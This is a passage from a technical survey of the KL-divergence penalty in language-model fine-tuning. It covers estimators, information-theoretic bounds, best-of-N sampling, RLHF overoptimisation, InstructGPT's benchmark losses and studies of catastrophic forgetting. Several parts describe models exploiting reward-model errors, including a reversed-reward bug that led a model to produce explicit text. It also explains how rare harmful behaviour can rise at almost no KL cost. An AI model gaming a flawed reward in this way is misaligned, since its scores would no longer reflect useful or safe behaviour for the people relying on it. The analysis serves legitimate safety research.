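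With K1, the first effect averages to zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise some only by lowering others. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward, but adds noise and no penalty when it is in the loss.

Using K3 as a penalty in the reward can push the model further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model outputs "No" 10% of the time and the changed model has drifted to 1%. To undo the drift, training should make "No" more likely. For a sampled "No", K1 is ln(0.01/0.1), or −2.3, and subtracting this negative penalty raises the reward. K3 for the same response is +6.7, so subtracting it lowers the reward, and training makes "No" even rarer.

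Using K3 in the loss pulls the model back towards the reference, but it follows the gradient of forward KL at each token, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives. The resulting model therefore differs from the one a reverse KL penalty would produce. In the previous section's example, where the reference model behaved safely 20% of the time, a reverse KL penalty with *β* = 0.25 led to 93% safe behaviour. With the same *β*, Tang and Munos's formula for the best model under a forward KL penalty gives 81%.

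Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations, both on paper and in training runs that used freshly sampled responses:

| Estimator | Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Biased (zero on average) | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased (forward KL at each token) | Stable |

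One study trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, with the weight of the KL penalty, *β*, ranging from 0.05 to 1. Putting the K1 estimator of the KL divergence in the loss made several runs unstable. The models from stable runs did about as well as one trained without a penalty, as the theory predicts. With the K3 estimator in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every value of *β*.

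Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. At *β* = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy with K1 was 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's was 15.94% higher on mathematics but only 3.65% higher on the sciences. The correct gradient helped both models, but the large gain outside the training subject may be specific to Qwen.

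These results give less evidence about whether a KL penalty protects abilities. Accuracy generally fell as *β* rose, and in another experiment, on predicting the behaviour of computer code, the run without a penalty did best. Shah and colleagues also measured forward KL and the variety of the models' outputs, but neither explained why K1 in the reward performed better.

K3 in the loss is nevertheless common. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek made popular, uses it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current model's probability for a token to the probability the model gave that token when it generated the text. Differentiating this product captures both effects of the weights, so the gradient for each token is unbiased. DeepSeek made the change because the original K3 puts unlimited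 weight on tokens that the current model makes much less likely than the reference model does, which made training unstable. Shah and colleagues found that another remedy is to put the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, but this needs fresh samples. When training reuses text from an older version of the model, all four combinations in the table are biased, though the same two remained stable in their tests.

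*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the corrected K3. It also recommends recording the estimator and its placement with every result, because two developers who both report *β* = 0.1 may have applied quite different penalties, and one of them may have applied none.

### What a limit guarantees

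Suppose a developer has measured the divergence properly and it is within budget. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far any score can have moved. If the score for each response lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|\text{average score}_{\text{changed}} - \text{average score}_{\text{ref}}\big| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to at most 10 percentage points. The limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it no longer restricts the change.

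This guarantee holds for either direction of KL and for every score that depends only on the prompt and the response, including scores for abilities that nobody thought to test. But it applies only to the prompts on which the divergence was measured, and *D* has to be the divergence for the whole response. To stay within 0.02 nats over 1,000 tokens, a model may diverge by an average of only 0.00002 nats a token. Few useful interventions are likely to change a model so little. For the film-review model, at 6.76 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 184 points. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which replaces the right-hand side with √(1 − *e*<sup>−D</sup>), never exceeds 100 points and is tighter at large divergences, but here it still allows a change of 99.9 points.

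Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that a small divergence implies that the reference model's capabilities are largely preserved. This inference is sound when the divergence is hundredths of a nat. At several nats, the capabilities may well survive, since a model can change its tone a great deal without forgetting any chemistry, but the KL divergence is no longer evidence that they did. Even capping the change at 10 percentage points leaves plenty of room for failures that happen once in a thousand responses.

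For a choice between two options, one can calculate the exact cost of a change instead of relying on a general inequality. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asks how much divergence it takes to reverse a model's preference. If the reference model picks an option with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, bringing that probability down to one half takes a reverse KL of

$$\frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1}{4\,p_0(1-p_0)}$$

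Lowering the probability of a choice from 90% to 50% takes a divergence of at least 0.51 nats, as in the yes-or-no example. Starting from 99% it takes 1.61 nats, and from 99.9% it takes 2.76 nats. The divergence for the whole response must be at least as large, because the choice is only one feature of the response. A limit of 0.5 nats on a prompt therefore rules out reversing a 90% preference on that prompt. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound, which at 0.51 nats would allow the probability to fall from 90% to about 40%.

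The protection weakens when the limit applies to an average over prompts. An average of 0.05 nats over 100 prompts allows 5 nats in total, which is enough to reverse nine such preferences if responses to the other prompts don't change. The threshold also applies to changes that the developer wants. If a model complies with a dangerous request 99% of the time, making it refuse more than half the time requires a divergence of at least 1.61 nats on that prompt. A tight limit that includes dangerous prompts could therefore prevent the safety improvement.

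Park tested the idea by changing the prompt instead of the weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave advice on business dilemmas, first with neutral wording and then with added pressure, such as looming bankruptcy. Pressure reversed the advice in two of the four dilemmas with thresholds below 0.3 nats and in none of the nine with thresholds above 1 nat. The sample is small, but the results fit the prediction that strong preferences are harder to reverse.

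### Best-of-N sampling

For best-of-*N* sampling, the KL-based guarantee can be compared with the best possible one. The reference model generates *N* responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The weights stay the same, but the distribution of responses changes, and a flawed reward model may give worse responses higher scores.

Many papers give the reverse KL of best-of-*N* sampling as ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which the reward model prefers. At most, the changed distribution always returns the preferred response, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any *N*. The formula gives 1.84 nats at *N* = 16 and keeps growing with *N*. It is nearly exact for long responses, which the model rarely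 repeats.

With 1.84 nats, Pinsker's inequality caps the change in any score at 96 points and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality caps it at 92. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, derive a tighter limit that depends on the starting score. Suppose a fraction *q* of the reference model's responses to a prompt are correct. In the worst case, the reward model ranks every wrong response above every correct one. The program then returns a correct response only if all *N* are correct, which happens with probability *q*<sup>N</sup>. In the best case it returns a correct response whenever at least one of the *N* is correct. The new score must therefore lie between

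$$q^N \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - (1-q)^N$$

Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that the same limits hold for any score between 0 and 1, and that no better ones exist unless one knows something about the reward model. For *N* = 16 the two approaches compare as follows, using the better of the two KL-based inequalities:

| Reference model's score | Possible scores from the KL limit | Possible scores from the tight limit |
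|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0–93% | 0–15% |
| 10% | 0–100% | 0–81% |
| 50% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 90% | 0–100% | 19–100% |
| 99% | 7–100% | 85–100% |

The two limits differ most at the extremes, which are often what matters in safety work. If the reference model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the KL limit allows the rate to reach 93%, but under the tight limit it can't exceed 15%. In the middle of the range neither limit is useful, and even the tight one allows a 90% score to fall to 19%. A fall that large would require a reward model that consistently scores wrong answers above right ones, which a developer would probably notice.

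The same approach works for other changes if the developer can compute both models' probabilities. The program samples responses from the reference model, computes how many times more probable each is under the changed model, and sorts them from the largest ratio to the smallest. A score could rise the most if it is high on exactly the responses at the top of the list, so adding up the ratios from the top gives the upper limit for every starting score. This method keeps the whole spread of the ratios, which a KL figure reduces to one average.

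Kulynych and Asoodeh tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after changes that were not meant to alter its behaviour. When they moved the model to different serving software, the limits on how often it would comply with harmful requests stayed within 5 percentage points of the original rate on StrongREJECT, one of three safety tests. When they stored the weights at lower precision to save memory, the limits became loose. In one such case the measured rate came close to the lower limit, so the loose limits partly reflected a real change in behaviour. Safety training usually changes a model's responses more than these modifications do, so a developer who wants to know its effect on a particular score will generally have to measure that score.

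## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers usually use the KL penalty in RLHF for two purposes. The first is to keep the model producing text that the reward model can score accurately. A reward model learns from human judgements of fairly ordinary responses, so its scores for strange text are little better than guesses, and training tends to find strange text that scores well. The second purpose, which is much broader, is to preserve everything the model could already do, including tasks that never come up in RLHF training.

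### Holding the divergence near a target

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adapted the penalty from earlier work on music and dialogue. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They put the penalty in the reward, subtracting *β* times the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original model's from the reward model's score for each response. People judged only the style of the continuations, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

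The penalty protects little besides the fluency of the text, as one accident showed. A coding error reversed the reward, but the penalty still kept the model's output close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, in readable prose, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers discovered the problem only after training had finished.

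Runs with the same *β* but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore had the program adjust *β* during training:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right) \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The clip function keeps the error *e*<sub>t</sub> between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target KL divergence is 6 nats and the model is at 9, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2, so *β* rises by 2%. At 5.4 nats the error is −0.1 and *β* falls by 1%. Doubling *β* takes at least 35 updates. The rule resembles the multiplier updates in primal-dual unlearning, except that it changes *β* by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

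The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, over continuations of only 24 tokens. These targets made runs comparable, but Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee at such levels, so they were not a useful limit on lost ability. The controller can also fail. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run in which the model drifted so far that the penalty came to outweigh the reward, and the reward began to fall halfway through.

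A KL penalty also cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise text, using a fixed *β* of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit, and labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do. The original model already copied sometimes, so the penalty probably did little to discourage copying.

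### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far training can go before raising the reward model's score stops improving the responses. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the gold model) instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model (the proxy) and scored its responses with the gold model.

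As the divergence grew, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Write *d* for the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model, and *a* and *b* for constants fitted separately to each method and reward model. The gain in gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The gain peaks where its slope is zero, which for best-of-*N* sampling is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). It falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the gain peaks at 4 nats, and at 16 nats the responses are no better than the original model's. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>a/b − 1</sup> and, by the formula, returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

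Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data up to *N* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to *N* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They doubt that the formula for reinforcement learning holds near the origin, where its slope is infinite. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Language model size mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

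Overoptimization also occurs in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that adjust a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The formula that fitted reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score.

Most of Gao and colleagues' training runs had no KL penalty. Adding one at several strengths did not measurably change the gold score at a given KL. The penalty made the model settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that already limits how far each update moves the model,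 and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

If the finding holds more widely, a developer can use the penalty to choose a point on the curve but not to get a better curve. A limit in nats set for one method also doesn't apply to another, because the gold score both improved and deteriorated at far higher KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-*N* sampling.

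The right limit also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. They prove that with *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

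$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that would be suitable for a given prompt. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats allows four, if there are enough comparisons. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget does not raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

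They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and fit the results better than formulas in which the gain grows with *M* itself or its square root. The theory gives a developer a rule for increasing a budget as data accumulates, but it doesn't supply the starting budget, because *p* is hard to measure.

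### InstructGPT's losses on public tests

Overoptimisation concerns the penalty's first job. OpenAI's InstructGPT models provide a well-known test of the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, on demonstrations written by people, and then applied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model. People liked the results, but scores on several public tests fell. OpenAI then added a term to the penalised objective:

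$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\ln p(x)\big]$$

The new term rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. The coefficients were *β* = 0.02 and *γ* = 27.8. For the models with 175 billion parameters, with a few worked examples in each prompt where the test allowed it, the scores were:

| Test | GPT-3 | KL penalty only | KL penalty and pretraining text |
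|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct answers, and the other scores measure overlap with reference answers or translations. Mixing pretraining text into the training recovered most of the losses in the table, and labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it.

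The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model with only the KL penalty scored 13.1, and the model with the added term scored 15.2. Reinforcement learning may not have caused most of this loss, because a GPT-3 model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8. The comparison is loose, because that model had trained on the demonstrations for longer than the model from which reinforcement learning started. But a KL penalty towards a fine-tuned model cannot restore capabilities that the fine-tuning has already removed.

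OpenAI also tried the simpler remedy of strengthening the KL penalty on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using GPT-3 itself as the reference. Even at *β* = 2, 100 times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuAD did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing in pretraining text with a weight *γ* of 20 or more recovered the scores at this size.

The researchers concluded that the pretraining data was critical. One likely reason is that the KL penalty compared the two models only on the changed model's responses to customers' prompts, whereas the added term averages over many kinds of human-written text. Maximising this term amounts to minimising a forward KL from the distribution of that text, which is more sensitive to lost behaviour than reverse KL.

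The KL penalty was still needed for its original purpose. Even with the pretraining text, human ratings were best with *β* between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. Adding the pretraining text also doubled the training time, because OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every response in the reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as many episodes, its scores on DROP and SQuAD fell slightly below GPT-3's despite the added pretraining text.

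### The penalty as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the KL penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best possible model would always give the highest-scoring response, so its responses would lose all variety and its probabilities would no longer indicate how uncertain it is.

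With the penalty, the best model, *p*\*, is the reference model reweighted by exp(*r*/*β*) and divided by *Z*, as in the earlier example. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(*r*/*β*) as the evidence, and *p*\* as the posterior. The example started from 20% safe behaviour, or odds of 1 to 4. At *β* = 0.5, the evidence favours safe responses by a factor of *e*<sup>2</sup>, or 7.4. The new odds are 7.4 to 4, which gives the 65% in the earlier table.

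The training objective fits the same reading. Substituting the formula for *p*\* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

Since *Z* does not depend on the model being trained, raising the objective is the same as moving the model closer to the posterior. KL-penalised training is therefore a form of variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior that is too hard to compute directly.

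Korbak and colleagues use this to separate a badly chosen target from a failure to reach it, a distinction that is useful for understanding side effects. A model may lose an ability because the reward model gives low scores to responses that show it, so that the posterior lacks the ability too. The model may also lose an ability that the posterior keeps, because training fails to reach the posterior. For example, if a reward model gives every answer to a chemistry question the same score, the posterior for that question equals the prior, and any change in the model's answers is a failure of training. A developer could fix the first kind of loss by changing the reward, but the second requires a change to the training, such as InstructGPT's extra text.

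The Bayesian reading offers little help in choosing *β*, as its proponents acknowledge. The developer sets the strength of the evidence by hand, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data and the statistical model determine it. The reading also did not explain why reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL in earlier experiments.

### Reward gain and the two directions of KL

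A more recent result gives the exact relation between reward and divergence at the optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the same posterior. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \ln Z$$

Averaged over responses from *p*\*, the left side is the reverse KL. Averaged over responses from the reference model, it is minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels ln *Z* and leaves

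$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big(\text{KL}(p^* \| p_{\text{ref}}) + \text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \| p^*)\big)$$

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the worked example at *β* = 0.5, the reverse KL is 0.47 nats and the forward KL is 0.42. Half their sum is 0.45, which equals the rise from 20% to 65%.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this as disproving the square-root relation. That seems too strong, because *β* also changes as the budget grows. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, both divergences are *s*²/(2*β*²) and the gain is *s*²/*β*, which equals *s*√(2KL). So the square-root relation is correct for normally distributed rewards, and it matches Aouad and colleagues' limit when comparisons are plentiful. It fails for other rewards, such as the pass-or-fail reward in the example.

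The gain equals the covariance, over the reference model's responses, between the reward and the weight exp(*r*/*β*)/*Z*. A developer can therefore estimate the best possible gain before any training. Fewer than a thousand responses per prompt are usually enough, although small values of *β* need more. Repeating the estimate for different values of *β* gives the largest gain available at each KL divergence.

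Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with this limit, on a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model and a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. Best-of-*N* sampling came close to the limit at every KL. PPO and GRPO fell well short of it, even with the best settings from an extensive search, which means that reinforcement learning had moved these models further than their gains in reward required. The extra divergence did not necessarily cause harm, but under a KL budget it would have left less divergence available for improving safety.

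These comparisons use the same reward model for optimisation and scoring, so they don't show which method people would prefer. The paper's theory does cover errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the formula for *p*\* multiplies that response's weight by a further *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, which is 2.7 at *β* = 1 and 55 at *β* = 0.25. Weakening the penalty therefore magnifies mistakes quickly. Averaging the scores of *n* reward models makes the resulting loss shrink roughly as 1/√*n*, but only if their errors cancel out on average, so it doesn't remove a mistake that they all share.

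### Reasoning models and weaker penalties

The penalty remains standard in RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it in the usual objective because a model may exploit errors in the reward model. But developers now train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A good checker has few errors to exploit, so the penalty is mostly unnecessary for preventing such exploitation.

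Some developers have dropped the penalty in this kind of training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues omitted it from DAPO, an open-source training system they released in 2025, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), argue that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the model moves, and that training without a reference model saves memory and computation. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers kept a penalty but found that a weak one, or none, can improve results in mathematics, which agrees with the accuracy losses that Shah and colleagues saw at higher values of *β*.

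None of these reasons addresses the penalty's second purpose. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when *β* = 0, the objective does not refer to the base model, which can allow catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. A program that checks mathematical answers does not test a model's French or whether it refuses dangerous requests.

Other developers keep a weak penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical coefficient for training with checkable answers, and uses *β* = 1 only as a stress test. Shah and colleagues used 0.005 in asynchronous training, where the model learns from text written by a version several updates older. On an arithmetic puzzle, some of these runs were unstable without a penalty, and even this small penalty stabilized them when the estimator was suitable. This benefit is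 separate from any effect the penalty had on other abilities.

Developers can also change the reference model. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training mathematical reasoning, uses Ziegler and colleagues' rule for adjusting *β*, but measures the divergence from a recent version of the model being trained. This limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model.

In a reference reset, the developer trains with a penalty for a while, makes the current model the new reference, and continues training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with weaker penalties towards the original model. In theory, *i* rounds with a coefficient of *β* lead to the same model as one round with a coefficient of *β*/*i*, because each round multiplies a response's probability, before normalization, by another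 factor of exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is its reward. In practice, resets did better than a low coefficient from the start, and better than one that fell from *β* to *β*/2, *β*/3 and so on. The researchers attribute this to each new reference keeping the model near responses for which the reward model has already proved reliable.

Resetting the reference makes a KL budget harder to interpret. In the worked example, one round at *β* = 1 raises safe behaviour from 20% to 40%, with a divergence of 0.11 nats from the original model. A second round raises it to 65%, with a divergence of 0.12 nats from the new reference. The two figures add up to 0.23 nats, but the final model's divergence from the original is 0.47 nats. A developer who resets the reference therefore has to keep a copy of the original model and measure the divergence from it separately.

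## Does a small KL divergence mean little harm?

Developers tend to conclude that a model has lost little capability when an intervention produces only a small KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality supports that conclusion only when the divergence is at most a few hundredths of a nat per response, and only on the prompts where the developer measured it. For larger divergences or other prompts, the conclusion depends on whether the models that diverged most from their starting point in past training runs also forgot the most. Researchers have tested this mainly on models learning new skills, such as chemistry or arithmetic puzzles, and less often on safety training.

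### Forgetting and distance on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence on a new task predicts how much a model forgets about everything else. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for its own correct answers. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools.

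For each task, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, then gave them six tests unrelated to the training. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, MMLU tests general knowledge, and HumanEval tests Python programming. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating popular misconceptions, and IFEval measures whether it follows precise instructions. Scores on these tests hardly changed after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old abilities, and the loss was largest in the mathematics experiment.

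Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss under both methods. The best predictor was the forward KL from the original model, averaged over prompts from the new task. In the language models, a quadratic curve in this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

They also built a toy version that they could train to completion hundreds of times. A small network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The forward KL on the digits predicted this forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in the activations did no better.

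The toy task shows how a model's output distribution can change a lot without the model becoming more accurate. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the five even labels a probability of 20% for every even digit, which already gives it perfect accuracy. Training it to answer "0" for every even digit might raise that label to 96% and lower the other four to 1% each. The network's answers are as correct as before, but the forward KL is 2.08 nats.

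The researchers tested whether the divergence matters more than the training method. Of the labellings that were always correct, they calculated the one closest to the original network's probabilities for each image. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. So the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from the final model it produces rather than from the training method itself. Rewarding a model's own correct answers makes them more likely in roughly their existing proportions, while training on answers from another source can move the model far from its original probabilities.

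Forward KL runs in the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty, but this may matter little, since reverse KL also predicted forgetting in the toy setting, with an R² of 0.93. The choice of prompts matters more when setting a KL limit for safety training. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task because nobody can list all of a model's old abilities. In refusal training, the new task consists of dangerous prompts, and the model's responses to these are supposed to change. A developer could still use the finding to choose between two equally safe versions, by preferring the one with the smaller divergence on those prompts. The finding doesn't provide a safe number of nats, because the curve relating divergence to forgetting has to be fitted to a particular model and task.

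### Where the prediction fails

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but KL predicted forgetting less well in their experiments. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in performance on tasks the model had not been trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests. Across 18 runs with their two smallest models, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit).

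The correlation is weak partly because it pools different tasks. Supervised training on Countdown produced KL divergences of around 800 to 1,250, compared with 3 to 61 for the other two tasks, without a matching increase in forgetting. Taking the logarithm of the KL divergence reduces the influence of those extreme runs and raises the correlation to about 0.6.

The more serious problem appears within a single task. These are the results for training on general knowledge:

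| Model | Training | Forward KL | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Supervised, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Supervised, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |

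Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, as it did for the other two tasks. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six combinations of model and task. KL divergence therefore identified the least damaging method but did not help rank the other two. Qwen also lost 14 points with a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost almost nothing at 4.1, so a limit of 3.5 would have accepted the Qwen model and rejected the Llama model. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which may explain some of the smaller reversals in ranking.

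Their other experiments suggest that training on answers the model recently wrote itself, rather than the KL penalty, protects old abilities in this kind of training. Removing the penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction-following. Supervised training also caused little forgetting when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data.

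Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained the same Qwen model that Shenfeld and colleagues used on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The final model kept more of its earlier abilities than the supervised one, although its forward KL from the original model was larger. They measured the divergence on prompts from the old tasks, where it should be most informative about lost ability.

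The researchers suggest that a model's internal structure predicts how well it keeps its capabilities better than KL divergence does. After two passes through the training data, the reinforcement-learning model still used 72.5% of the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that the original had relied on, compared with 59.0% for the supervised model. But they identified those heads using chemistry questions, the subject of the new training, so it is unclear why keeping them should preserve common sense or programming ability. The experiment also covers only one model.

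### Rare behaviour at almost no cost

All these studies measure average scores on ordinary tests. A safety developer may worry more about something that the model does once in a thousand responses, and such a change hardly affects the divergence. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of a harmful behaviour from *p* to *q* and leaves all other responses in their old proportions. The reverse KL is

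$$D = q \ln \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Raising the behaviour from one in a million to one in a thousand gives 0.001 × ln 1,000, or 0.0069, minus about 0.0010 from the second term. The total is about 0.006 nats. For a model that writes a million responses a day, the behaviour has gone from about once a day to a thousand times a day. Other increases from one in a million cost the following:

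| New rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 |

The divergence is small because the logarithm grows slowly and is multiplied by the small *q*. Raising a behaviour's probability to one in a thousand from one in a billion, instead of from one in a million, only about doubles the divergence. Forward KL, which is less sensitive to new behaviour, is only 0.001 nats.

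This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which at 0.006 nats limits the change in any rate to 5.4 percentage points. The rate here changed by 0.1 points. The change is also difficult to detect from samples. About 37% of the time, a sample of 1,000 responses would contain no instance of the harmful behaviour. Both the K1 and K3 estimates of the divergence would then be close to zero or slightly negative, and so would look reassuring for the same reason that a direct test for the behaviour did.

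### Catastrophic Goodhart

An average can also change a lot while the divergence stays tiny, if the rare responses have extreme consequences. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this happens to the average reward in RLHF. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They write the reward model's score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a response and *X* is the error in the score.

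The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high threshold falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are an example, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

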